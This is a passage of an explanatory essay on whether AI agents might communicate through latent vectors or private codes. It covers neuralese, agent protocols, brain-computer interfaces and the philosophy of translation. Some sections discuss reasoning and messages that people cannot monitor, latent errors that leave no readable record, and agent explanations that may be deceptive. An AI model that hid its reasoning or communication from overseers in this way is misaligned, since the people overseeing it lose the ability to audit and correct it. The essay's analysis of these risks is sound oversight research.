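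Mistakes are also harder to trace. Fu and colleagues found cases in which the Sharer misunderstood a question and led the Receiver to a wrong answer. If the Sharer had written its analysis in English, a person could have read it and found the misunderstanding. Yang and colleagues warn that latent errors can spread from agent to agent without leaving a readable record. Zou and colleagues added a debugging mode that converts latent thoughts into text, but the text may leave out whatever caused the error.

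For these reasons Liu recommends latent messages mainly for closely linked agents that use the same model or compatible ones, need to respond quickly, and are exchanging intermediate results that no user has to see. He recommends text when people need to check the messages or the agents belong to different organisations.

### "Neuralese" outside research

Public discussion of wordless communication often uses the word "neuralese", whose meaning has changed. Andreas and colleagues proposed it in *Translating Neuralese* (2017) for the vectors that small neural networks learned to send one another while playing games together. Baronchelli describes their wording, "we might call", as tentative.

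By September 2026, people were using the term "neuralese" mainly for the hidden reasoning of a single model. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that if this was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. The report was about how one model reasons, so it isn't evidence that AI agents send each other vectors.

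The word's meaning broadened further on 8 December 2026, when Microsoft published a safety report that uses it for any AI reasoning or communication that people can't see or understand. That would include GlossoGen's five-character codes, even though they are text. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote the same day that agents were beginning to communicate "in language that humans don't understand, called neuralese". Scribner covered his warning in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (2026). *What is 'neuralese'?* (Modern Robotics, 2026) points out that Microsoft did not say which agents were doing this or how often.

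There is little public evidence that commercial agents exchange vectors. In the best-known case of unplanned communication between agents, the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, the agents used directory names and files. The 18 main methods in Liu's survey come from research papers and preprints. Engineers do reuse KV caches in working systems, but Liu distinguishes this from communication because its purpose is to avoid processing the same text twice, not to tell another agent something.

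### Would human language be left for the last step?

In Ribbonfarm's *Life After Language* (2023), the writer Venkatesh Rao predicted that machines would soon have little use for human language among themselves. He expected them to use a more efficient and expressive latent language, "closer to a mind-meld than communication". Machines would then use human language mainly to talk to people, as a "last-mile" technology, like the final stretch of cable that connects a home to a telephone network. He also predicted that the machines' languages would develop independently as they found more reasons to talk to each other that had nothing to do with people.

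Rao was right that machines can communicate this way, and there is good evidence that it can be faster than writing text. It is less clear that it is also more expressive. A continuous thought can hold several options at once, and a cache preserves details that a summary would omit. But in controlled tests so far, receivers have often gained little from this extra detail, and have sometimes done better without it.

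There is little sign yet of independent development. Latent messages are very far from human language in form. They also differ in structure, because they can blend alternatives and deliver thousands of numbers at once, but they seem much closer in meaning. The models learned from human text, and in these experiments their designers trained or tested them on questions with human answers. Zou and colleagues found that latent thoughts about medical questions occupied nearly the same region of the model's internal space as the tokens of written answers. This overlap is only a rough measure of meaning, but it doesn't suggest new concepts. A better test of Rao's prediction would be to study agents that had spent a long time communicating through vectors about something people never discuss.

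Evidence from people offers some support for taking words out of a machine's reasoning. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) note that people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do arithmetic and reason about what others are thinking. They argue that language belongs at a model's boundary and not in its internal workings, although this would make the model harder to audit. But people who think without words still need shared signals to communicate.

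Copies of one model can avoid that need by passing on their caches, so the boundary between them is less like the boundary between two people. Models from different companies have no common internal format. As Brian Slesinsky pointed out in a comment on Rao's post, if they used English, the companies wouldn't have to agree on a new language, and future versions of a model could still read it. Rao's forecast therefore seems most plausible within a single company's system, where many copies of a model run side by side. That system would still use human language to communicate with other companies' machines as well as with people.

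## How would people and machines communicate in mixed systems?

Copies of one model can exchange caches because they share an internal format. People and machines share no such format, so some messages in a hybrid system must take a form that a human brain can use. That form depends on how closely the system joins people and machines. People and AI agents can work as a team and send each other messages. A person can also write or talk with a language model's help, and may pick up some of its wording. In the closest arrangements, electrodes or magnetic coils connect a brain to a computer, or through a computer to another brain.

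### Inventing a vocabulary together

In an earlier study, pairs of Llama 3 models played a naming game with invented words, and their languages became more structured but often used one word for several things. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 of those model pairs with 15 pairs of people playing the same game and another 15 people who each played it with Llama 3 70B.

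As before, the players learned random words such as "watopo" for coloured shapes, then used them to communicate for four rounds. The partners took turns as speaker and listener, and the listener had to pick the speaker's target out of four options. The researchers told every participant that their partner was human, and nine of the 15 who played with the model believed it.

People found the words hard to learn and could reproduce only about 10% from memory after studying them twice. But human pairs improved quickly once they began to communicate, from 52% success in the first round to 80% in the fourth, where guessing would give 25%. Pairs of models did well from the start but hardly improved. Mixed pairs succeeded about 66% of the time and finished below the other two groups, although their scores were still rising.

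In the final vocabularies of human pairs, 84% of the words were distinct, compared with 62% for model pairs. People also preferred shorter words, reused fewer strings of letters and varied the order of a word's parts more. On all these measures, the vocabularies of mixed pairs were more human-like than model-like.

However, the mixed pairs' more human-like vocabularies were less systematic than those of the model pairs. They scored lower on a standard measure of compositionality, which checks whether similar meanings have similar names. Some people showed number by repeating a word, as Facebook's bargaining bots seem to have done, so that "pufepufe" meant two green shapes. This works for two or three shapes but is impractical for larger numbers. In all three groups, pairs with more structured vocabularies understood each other better.

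Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner. That is plausible, since the model took its words from a list in its prompt, and its word choices could change as soon as the list did. But one player in each mixed pair was a person, so the pair's vocabulary would probably resemble human vocabularies to some degree even if neither player had adapted.

The result also comes from a single model. Kouwenhoven (2025) adds in *Collaborative meaning-making*, the thesis version of the study, that pairs of a smaller model, OLMo 2 7B, could not reliably beat chance. He also suggests that the models may have found a shortcut. If the four options on screen are different enough, a vague word is enough to identify the target. The models' ambiguous vocabularies might therefore partly reflect the game rather than a lasting preference.

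People would probably have less influence where they are few or slow. In this experiment, the person took half the turns, and the game waited for them. Suppose instead that one person joins 20 agents and any two members of the group are equally likely to talk. Only 20 of the 210 possible pairs, about one in ten, would include the person. If the agents also exchange a hundred messages in the time the person takes to read one, they could settle most of their conventions before the person says anything.

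A minority can still influence a group's language, as the small, stubborn groups in the naming game did. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the languages of human groups adapted to the abilities of a few members. But the majority has a reason to adapt only if it needs the minority to understand. Agents that regularly have to give a person instructions have this reason, but agents whose supervisor reads a summary at the end of the day mostly don't.

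### When people pick up words from models

People adapt to models too, and researchers can already measure this in ordinary English. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the word "delve", which the model used unusually often, became more common in scientific abstracts and peer reviews. This is weak evidence that people's own language changed, because authors can paste in model-written text.

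Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore studied unscripted speech. They had OpenAI's models edit human-written texts to see which words the models favoured. They then looked for those words in podcast conversations, using a classifier to filter out scripted episodes. The latest version covers 737,083 hours of conversation recorded between 2017 and April 2026.

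Words become more or less popular for many reasons, so the researchers estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT. They based each estimate on a combination of other words that the models did not favour and whose use had followed the same course before the release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" was about 44% higher than estimated. The rise was about 30% in business and education podcasts, with no clear change in sports. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

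The use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, and in the last six months of the data it was 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts. By then the word had become a well-known sign of AI-generated text, and Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it. OpenAI's newer models also used it less. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than before.

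An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that talking to a chatbot can change the words people use. The participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. Participants described the new pictures only minutes after the game, so the experiment can't show how long the habit lasts.

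People pick up words from each other about as much as they do from chatbots. The main difference is that a chatbot talks to many more people. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network in which one source always used the same word. When the source was linked to many agents, its word spread much further than when it was an ordinary member of the network, and reached agents that had never interacted with it.

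People can also narrow the gap with machines by adopting their wording, but so far they have narrowed it only slightly. "Delve" and "meticulous" were already English words, and people have only changed how often they use them. This kind of borrowing also depends on exposure. Hundreds of millions of people read what chatbots write to them, but hardly anyone reads the messages that agents write to one another, so people are unlikely to pick up a code such as "@D8fB" in the same way.

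### Implants that turn brain signals into words

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain and turns them into commands, text or sound. The most capable interfaces for speech are designed for people who can no longer speak clearly, often because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who used a brain implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles used for speech. When he tries to say a sentence, a neural network converts the signals into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English, updating them every 80 milliseconds. Language models then find the most likely sequence of words from a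 vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read them aloud.

A man with a brain implant communicated at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with about six when he typed with a head-controlled mouse. The implant restored only part of the speed of speech, since ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. That review also reports earlier peaks of 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and 62 with one of 125,000. At six characters a word and about one bit per character, 56 words a minute is less than 6 bits per second.

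When the man repeated sentences from a screen, the best version of the system got more than 99% of the words right. At home, where he chose his own words, he rated only 53% of his sentences as completely correct. These sentences averaged about 11 words, so if errors were independent, 99% word accuracy would have made about 90% of them completely correct. On the same assumption, 53% suggests that about 94% of words were right. Card and colleagues note that fatigue, speaking rate and long utterances all affected accuracy.

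The system's mistakes also show how strongly it depends on English. One sentence that the man marked as mostly correct came out as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". Because the language models favour likely sequences of English words, an error can look like a normal sentence. The decoder can't produce anything outside its vocabulary. It reads his attempts to pronounce English words, which he has already chosen by the time the signals reach the electrodes.

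Decoding words that a person only imagines saying is harder. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports error rates of 14% to 33% for three people when the vocabulary was limited to 50 words, and 26% to 54% for two of them when it was 125,000 words. The imagined sentences were also in English.

Some newer systems convey more than words. At the University of California, Davis, researchers converted a man's brain signals directly into a voice and enabled a former singer to sing a scale. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports a delay of 10 milliseconds and says 94% of words were intelligible. In San Francisco, another team decoded speech and gestures at the same time, so two people with paralysis could make an avatar talk and move. NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech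 and body language* (2026) explains that decoders trained on speech and gestures separately did worse, because the brain activity for doing both is not simply the sum of the two. Tone and gesture add a lot to a conversation, but they are part of ordinary human communication. So far, speech implants have kept people's communication close to human language because their developers built them to restore speech.

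### What has passed between brains

These implants only carry messages out of the brain. To link two brains, a system must also deliver a signal that the receiver can perceive or act on. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) describes the first such link between people, demonstrated in August 2013. Two players defended a city in a computer game, but only one could see the screen. When that player imagined moving a hand, sensors on the scalp detected the change in brain activity. A magnetic pulse to the other player's brain then made that player's hand press the fire button.

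In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019) linked three people to play a simple version of Tetris. Two senders could see whether a falling block needed rotating to fill a gap, but the receiver, in another room, could not see the gap. Each sender looked at a light flashing 17 times a second to recommend rotating the block, or at one flashing 15 times a second to recommend leaving it. The flicker produced a matching rhythm in the sender's brain activity, which scalp sensors could detect. A magnetic pulse over the receiver's visual cortex then either made the receiver see a brief flash of light, meaning "rotate", or was too weak to do so, meaning "don't rotate".

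Five groups of three played the game and placed the block correctly in 81% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The software reversed one sender's advice in 10 of the 16 trials, and the receivers learned to rely on the other sender.

Each message was one bit. The computer took ten seconds to read a sender's choice, and safety rules required eight seconds between the two pulses, so the receiver got at most two bits in 18 seconds. That is about 0.1 bits per second, several hundred times slower than speech by Coupé and colleagues' estimate. The receiver's decisions reflected even less information. Jiang and colleagues calculated that each decision revealed 0.336 bits about the reliable sender's advice and 0.051 bits about the unreliable sender's, compared with one bit if communication were perfect. They estimate that the small number of trials could bias these figures by about 0.045 bits,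 so the unreliable sender's figure might be close to zero.

BrainNet's receiver saw either a flash or no flash; the system transmitted no thoughts about blocks or gaps. The receiver knew what each signal meant because the researchers had explained the game beforehand. In this respect, the system resembles Lewis's signalling game with the convention already supplied in English.

### Could linked brains share thoughts without language?

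Many people hope that brain links will let us communicate without language. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a 2026 review, describes brain-to-brain interfaces as bypassing "the constraints of conventional language and motor behavior". In 2020, Elon Musk said that an implant might make talking unnecessary in five to ten years. In *Super-cooperators*, Lupyan and Clark call this idea of transferring a thought directly from one mind to another "good old-fashioned telepathy", and argue that it is based on a mistake.

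They object that two brains do not share a code for thoughts. When Bob emails Alice, her computer can display his message only because engineers agreed on how to represent each letter. Nobody has agreed on a similar code for brains, so Alice's brain probably could not interpret the activity behind Bob's wish for truffle risotto. Even people who share a language differ more than they realise in what they mean by the same words. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of 100 people that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin", although each person assumed that others meant the same as they did.

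A computer might learn to translate between two brains, as a fuser does between two language models. But Fu and colleagues had plenty of training examples and could check whether the receiving model's answers were right. The speech implants also learn from examples with known answers. Card and colleagues trained their decoder only on sentences the man had read from a screen or confirmed to be correct, and it kept adjusting as his brain signals slowly shifted. To translate thoughts, a computer would need pairs of matching thoughts from Alice and Bob, and someone would have to establish that they matched. The obvious way is to ask both people what they are thinking, but then the training would involve language even if the finished link sent no words.

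Lupyan and Clark consider three ways around the problem. A link could send words, but then it would be an elaborate form of texting. A computer could convert every thought into a universal format, but there is no evidence yet that one exists, except perhaps for mental images and simple states such as enthusiasm. Or people could agree in advance on what each signal means, as the players of BrainNet did, but then they would have to learn a new code and might as well use the language they learned as children.

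The first of two good replies to this objection is that brains may be more alike than it implies. Xie and Alanwar describe research in which a listener's brain activity became coupled to the storyteller's, and lost that coupling when communication failed. In other research, speakers of English, Chinese and French who heard the same story had brain activity that fitted a common conceptual space. If that similarity extends to thoughts in general, a computer could learn to translate between brains from far fewer examples. Researchers could also match two people's brain activity by showing them the same scenes, without asking them to describe anything. But the people in the story studies were listening to language, so the similarity may partly reflect the language they were processing. The studies don't show that a private thought, such as Bob's wish for risotto, has a common format.

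A more promising approach is to let the brains learn to interpret each other's signals, without a translation system. Lupyan and Clark imagine opening a two-way channel between people's brains when they are young and keeping it open as they do schoolwork, move furniture and fall in love. Nobody would decide in advance what the signals meant. Similarly, in 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland imagined a hockey team that trained and played with wireless links between the players' brains. He thought the players might come to understand each other far better than language allows.

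Brains can learn to use unfamiliar signals. People who wear a device that vibrates when they face north soon know intuitively which way home is. With training, blind people can recognise objects using a camera that sends patterns of electrical stimulation to the tongue. Animal experiments show that a brain link can work without a shared language. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes an experiment in which activity from a trained rat's motor cortex guided electrical stimulation of a second rat's brain, and the second rat learned to perform the same task.

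These examples support the idea that people could learn to use a new channel, but not that it would carry thoughts. Two people moving a sofa can coordinate through pushes and pulls without having the same idea of the sofa. Lupyan and Clark expect brain links to help people coordinate in a similar way, by giving them a new means of influencing each other's actions. They know of no experiment that has linked brains for years and let them find a use for the connection. Today's brain links between people would also be far too slow for Churchland's hockey team.

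If such an experiment succeeded, the resulting code could be further from human language than anything a speech implant produces. Its signals would be patterns of stimulation that might overlap instead of following one another, and they could mark distinctions that mattered only to the two people who shared them. The code would still be a learned convention, so a third person who joined later would have to learn it.

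The linked pair would probably also need some of the controls that conversation provides. In *Brain-to-brain interfaces and the role of language in distributing agency*, Dingemanse (2017) considers selectivity a crucial feature of language. Speakers can decide which thoughts to make public, whereas an open channel might also carry their doubts, passing irritations and abandoned plans. If designers gave people a way to hold thoughts back, the link would work more like a conversation. *Der Raum zwischen unseren Köpfen* ("The Space Between Our Heads") predicts that as people refine brain links for working together, language or something like it will return "through the back door".

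## What holds machine communication close to human language?

Two language models usually already share a code because both learned from human text, whereas two people with linked brains would have to learn from scratch what each other's signals meant. This shared code is one of several reasons to expect machines to keep using human language with each other, although each reason would stop applying under certain conditions.

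### A language that both sides already know

The players in Lewis's signalling game need many rounds before a red light reliably means rain, but two agents that learned English in their early training on text can use the word "rain" in their first message, even if different companies built them. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as a shared baseline for populations of agents. The baseline includes habits of conversation as well as vocabulary, so an agent that doesn't understand a message can ask about it and expect a useful answer.

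Even if English is a poor code for machines, it could still be the best one available to two that have never communicated before. They would have to agree on any better code first, and the obvious way to do that is in English. A shared knowledge of English also helps when a sender departs from ordinary usage. For example, receivers worked out most of GPT-4o's coded flag descriptions without being taught the code.

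This advantage depends on what future models learn from. If developers trained them largely on messages between agents, all the models could learn any shorthand those messages contained. They would still have a common code, but people might no longer share it.

### From designed languages back to English

Engineers originally expected agents to need a language of their own. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) traces the first formal agent languages to the early 1990s, when researchers developed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). In 2000, a standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) approved a more precise successor, FIPA-ACL.

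The languages KQML and FIPA-ACL both drew on speech act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed to explain how people do things by speaking. "The window is open" might be information, a request to close the window or a warning about the cold, and a listener normally works out which from the context. In KQML and FIPA-ACL, each message included a label, called a performative, that specified its purpose.

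*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer's agent asking a shop for the price of item 66A. In FIPA-ACL, the agent would label its message "request" and write the question in a formal language. Another field would name the ontology, a formal account of the kinds of things the agents can discuss and how they are related. Computers could process such messages quickly, and the label made the purpose of each message unambiguous.

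Problems arose when two agents had different ontologies, for example if the buyer's defined a price as including tax and the shop's did not. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) notes that FIPA-ACL's ontology field was only a label, with no mechanism for reconciling the two definitions. Developers therefore had to agree on every concept in advance, which was a lot of work and meant the agents couldn't handle anything the ontology didn't cover.

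FIPA-ACL was also hard to check agents against, because it defined each performative by what the agents believed and intended. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) describes a rival approach based on public commitments. If an agent promises delivery by Friday, others can hold it to that commitment, whatever it intended.

Language models made much of this preparation unnecessary. The buyer's agent can now write "Find out how much item 66A costs!", and the shop's agent can infer that this is a request. If it isn't clear whether the price should include tax, either agent can ask. Bădică and colleagues note that this flexibility also has drawbacks. Natural language is ambiguous and takes more computation to process, the same message may get different responses, and an attacker has more ways to hide malicious instructions in it.

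Today's standards vary in how much they rely on human language. More than 150 organisations supported Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). An A2A message can contain text, structured data, a web address or raw bytes (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026), so an agent could send a hidden state as raw bytes without breaking the rules. But A2A assumes that agents know nothing about each other's models, memories or internal plans, so the receiver would normally have no way to use that state. Agents find one another through published "cards" that describe their skills, and in Ghumare's examples these descriptions are in English.

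Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)*, a standard published in December 2025, requires every agent or service that follows it to support English. If one agent sends program code in a language that the other doesn't support, the other should explain the problem in text. The standard also lets two parties define private formats, so English isn't their only option.

The designers reason that agents don't need to store information in the same way if each can translate a sentence into its own format. Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026), a slide presentation about the standard, gives an example in which an agent registers with a directory and describes itself as "idempotent", meaning that repeating a request to it has no further effect. The directory's language model misreads this and records the opposite. The directory then tells the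 agent what it has recorded, the agent corrects the mistake, and the directory changes the entry.

That exchange went well because the directory repeated what it had understood. *Beyond Message Passing* reviewed 18 agent protocols and found that they gave little support for such checking. An agent told to "book a flight to Springfield" can receive the instruction perfectly and still choose the wrong Springfield. Natural language makes it easy to ask which one is meant, but the protocols generally leave it to developers to make sure the agent asks.

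The need to work with strangers favours the most widely understood code, which doesn't have to be a human language. *G2CP* (2026), for example, proposes that agents base their messages on one shared graph of knowledge, with specialists following different kinds of links in it. This avoids conflicting ontologies, but only among agents with access to the same graph. English would lose its advantage if most companies adopted a common machine format that could also handle unexpected requests. FIPA-ACL's history suggests that handling unexpected requests would be harder to achieve than widespread adoption.

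### Reasoning in words

A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of computation it can do in sequence before it produces a token. A written chain of thought gets around this limit because the model can build on each result it has written down.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the best evidence that leading models rely on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks. METR, which assesses risks from advanced AI, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined their performance without reasoning on four benchmarks and also had information about their architecture. In May 2026 it reported that this evidence showed none of the models could carry out long chains of serial reasoning without a written chain of thought.

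Written reasoning greatly improved earlier models' performance on some problems. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on simple problems of increasing size, such as deciding which of two symbols appears more often in a list. With reasoning off or at the minimum, both models fell to the level of random guessing on the harder kinds of problem as the problems grew. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 was almost always right, but it had to write more for larger problems. Gemini improved too, though it wrote 8,000 to 9,000 tokens to find the majority in a list of 101 items. Other problems, such as finding the largest number in a list, needed no written reasoning.

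The benefit also appears on more familiar questions. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 55.9 on graduate-level science questions with reasoning turned on and 41.7 with it off, according to scores quoted in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design.

The content of a model's written reasoning steps matters, not just the extra computing time they provide. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical study, considers models that produce meaningless filler tokens before they answer. The filler lets a model do more calculations in parallel, but it doesn't let one calculation build on the result of another. Models that have learned to answer without writing out their steps face the same limit as models that never wrote them out.

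However, this argument supports using intermediate steps, which could also be vectors, like Hao and colleagues' continuous thoughts. Words have had a practical advantage so far because developers can train models on a huge supply of human reasoning, and even Hao and colleagues' method relied on written examples. That advantage would disappear if developers could train large models to reason at least as well in vectors. METR's conclusion about architecture applies to the models it examined in early 2026, before reports that OpenAI had built Astra differently.

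A later study, *TuringSpace* (2026), tested models on interactive spatial puzzles like those that websites use to tell people from machines. GPT-6 Astra did best with 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32% of the puzzles. Astra's low token use may not mean that written reasoning is becoming less important. The study found that stronger models concentrated their reasoning on the harder puzzles, which could explain much of the saving. It also doesn't show that Astra could do without written reasoning on a long mathematical proof.

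Even if models continue to reason in words, they could send each other messages in some other form. An agent might think through a diagnosis in English and then send "@D8fB". Reasoning in words makes messages in words more likely mostly because an agent that already has notes in English can pass them on without translating them.

### Records that people can read

Liu notes that a readable conversation between agents serves as an audit log and a debugging tool without any extra work. When a company receives the wrong goods, for example, it needs to find out whether its own agent asked for them or the supplier's agent misunderstood. If the two agents wrote to each other in English, an employee, the supplier, an auditor or a court can read the exchange. A company that replaced English with vectors would have to produce those records some other way.

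Payments are an early example of this need. The Linux Foundation reports that more than 60 organisations support a protocol for purchases made by agents, and that a compatible commerce standard can capture cryptographic evidence that the user agreed to buy. This evidence has to show what the user agreed to in terms a person or a bank can check, but it doesn't have to include everything the agents wrote while comparing prices.

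Researchers benefit from readable messages too. Najarro and colleagues point out that the systems studied in artificial life are seldom both complex and easy to understand. In a cellular automaton, a grid whose squares change according to fixed rules, anyone can look up what each square will do next. A language model is far more complicated inside, but researchers can read what a group of models write to each other and ask the models to explain it. In TerraLingua, a simulated society, an AI "anthropologist" pieced together the agents' history from their logs and the things they had made.

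Najarro and colleagues warn that the agents' explanations can be incomplete or deceptive, and recommend checking them against behaviour and the models' internal activity. But they say researchers can infer changes in vocabulary directly from the agents' dialogue. Baronchelli's experiments, in which agents gave featureless objects names like "red", suggest that this will sometimes be difficult unless the transcript also records what the agents chose.

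The need for records keeps machine communication close to human language only as far as people insist on seeing the messages themselves. If customers and auditors accept a summary, agents can use any code and write the summary afterwards. That summary might omit a misunderstanding that someone later needs to find. Rules requiring readable messages would solve this problem, but a company could also decide that the savings from a private code were worth the risk.

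### When is a private code worth the trouble?

A private code has to save more than it costs to set up. Suppose two agents spend C tokens agreeing on a code, which then saves them s tokens per message. If a fraction e of the coded messages causes a misunderstanding that takes r tokens to sort out, the average saving is s − er. As long as this is positive, the code pays for itself after

n = C / (s − er) messages

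For example, if agreeing on a code takes 3,000 tokens and using it saves 30 tokens per message, the savings make up for the setup after 100 messages. If 5% of messages cause a misunderstanding that uses 300 extra tokens, it takes 200 messages. At 10%, the savings never make up for the setup.

Strangers who communicate only once will almost always do better to use English, because the exchange is too short for a new code to save as much effort as it took to set up, and a mistake may be hard to correct after the conversation ends. Copies of one model are an exception. They can pass on a cache without agreeing on anything first, which could save time even in a single exchange.

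In an open market, an agent may contact 50 suppliers, each with a different model, and buy from only one. If it used a private code with each supplier, it would have to agree on 50 codes and would never use most of them again. A published format spreads that work over everyone who uses it, so agents will probably send prices, dates and quantities as structured data and use ordinary language for unusual requests and disputes. Bădică and colleagues say it is still an open question how efficient natural language would be for thousands of agents talking to each other, and this uncertainty gives large markets another reason to standardise routine messages.

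Closed teams of identical models are the most likely to move away from human language, because their code has to be set up only once and no outside company has to understand it. Such a team might use vectors for intermediate results when speed matters, and shorthand for instructions that it repeats thousands of times. Even for these teams, tests of latent communication have shown doubtful gains in accuracy, so developers would probably need to save time or computing costs to justify the change.

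Long projects give agents enough messages to make a code worth developing, but they also leave more time for developers to replace models with newer versions and for agents to lose track of earlier work that no longer fits in the text they can process at once. Najarro and colleagues describe a study in which six agents, some of them running on different models, kept their memories and routines in text files that they repeatedly reread. A new model could take over from files like these if they were in plain English. It might also learn a private code from examples, as newcomers did in GlossoGen, so the code could survive a change of model. People who joined the project or had to check its work would find the code much harder to learn, and their time could easily cost more than the tokens the agents had saved.

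## Could a machine language be impossible to translate?

Nobody could read Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, for about 50 years after archaeologists began to find tablets written in it. In 1952, the architect Michael Ventris worked out that the tablets recorded an early form of Greek. In 1940, nobody could tell whether the tablets were impossible to translate or just hadn't been translated yet. People who came across an unfamiliar code used by machines would have the same problem. Philosophers disagree about whether a language that nobody could ever translate is possible.

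### Too many translations

In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who meets people whose language has no known relatives. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" could also mean attached rabbit parts or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist could try to distinguish a rabbit from its parts by asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first need to know which local expression means "the same". If that expression means "part of the same animal as", the speaker's answer fits rabbit parts just as well.

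Quine concluded that linguists could write conflicting translation manuals that all fitted everything the speakers would ever do, and that no further fact would make one manual right and the others wrong. This gives no reason to think a code could be untranslatable, because if Quine is right, every code, like English, has more than one acceptable translation.

Noam Chomsky replied that evidence leaves more than one theory open in every science. Physicists don't conclude from this that there are no facts about physics. They choose the simplest theory and keep testing it, and linguists can do the same. Bouchacourt and Baroni's picture game shows how useful further tests can be. Someone who had watched the agents play only with photographs would probably have translated their symbols as names of objects, but the agents also succeeded with images of random noise, which contain no objects.

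Researchers can test machines far more freely than Quine's linguist could test people, because they can rerun a conversation with one input changed and record every number inside the machines. Quine could answer that some rival translations would survive all such tests. But those translations would also agree about everything the machines would do, so choosing between them would matter little to anyone working with the machines.

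### Could people recognise a language they couldn't translate?

In *On the very idea of a conceptual scheme*, Donald Davidson (1973) argued against the idea that groups of people might organise experience with profoundly different concepts. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he treated a conceptual scheme as a set of languages that people can translate into one another. Two schemes would therefore be different only if people could not translate between their languages.

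Davidson thought the idea of an untranslatable language made no sense, because we would have no reason to call something a language if we could translate none of it. If a speaker says "gavagai" when a rabbit is nearby, we can take the word to mean "rabbit" only if we assume that the speaker has noticed the rabbit. More generally, we have to assume that speakers are right about most ordinary things to work out what they mean. By the time we have good evidence that some noises are a language, we have therefore translated a lot of it.

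Thomas Nagel objected that reality may include things people could never conceive of. A person with a permanent mental age of nine can't understand Einstein's general theory of relativity, he pointed out, and other beings might be as far beyond us. He accused Davidson of idealism, here the view that nothing exists unless we could conceive of it. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, finds Nagel's argument against that view unconvincing and offers a different one, which he thinks gives us reason not to count Davidson as an idealist. Wang, in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, objects instead that Davidson refuted only one notion of a conceptual scheme, which came from Quine.

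Davidson's argument is weaker for machine codes, because researchers can show that a message carries information without translating it. Zhang and Emu did this by swapping in latent messages about the wrong question. Davidson might say that such a test shows only that the signals have effects, not that they mean anything. In that case the signals would not be a language in his sense, but they would still be a code, and people could have good evidence that it worked long before they could translate it.

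Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He thought that words get their meaning from the activities people use them in, which he called forms of life, and a lion's life is very different from ours. *If an alien could talk, could we understand it?* (2024) applies the idea to extraterrestrials and concludes that we would need a great deal of luck to understand each other, unless something like evolution had given them a form of life similar to ours.

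People could probably understand a talking lion at least some of the time, because people and lions have quite a lot in common. Both get hungry, feel pain and look after their young, and a zookeeper can often tell what a lion wants without any words.

Language models are almost the reverse of the lion, because they use our words but don't eat, sleep or raise children. Still, agents that book hotels or treat a sick alien are doing things people also do, so a translator can start from what the activity involves. A translator would have much less help with a code for something only machines do, such as merging the memories of two copies of a model.

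### Maps, odd categories and alien grammar

Nikhil Mahant describes what would make a language impossible to translate. In a passage that Bonnet quotes, he observes that human languages have expressions for certain kinds of things: names for objects, verbs for actions and sentences for facts. A species that evolved differently might divide the world into categories that we lack the mental capacity to grasp. Mahant calls the expressions of such a language radically untranslatable, because we would not even know what kind of meaning they had. Coining an English word would not help, since we would not know what the word was supposed to do.

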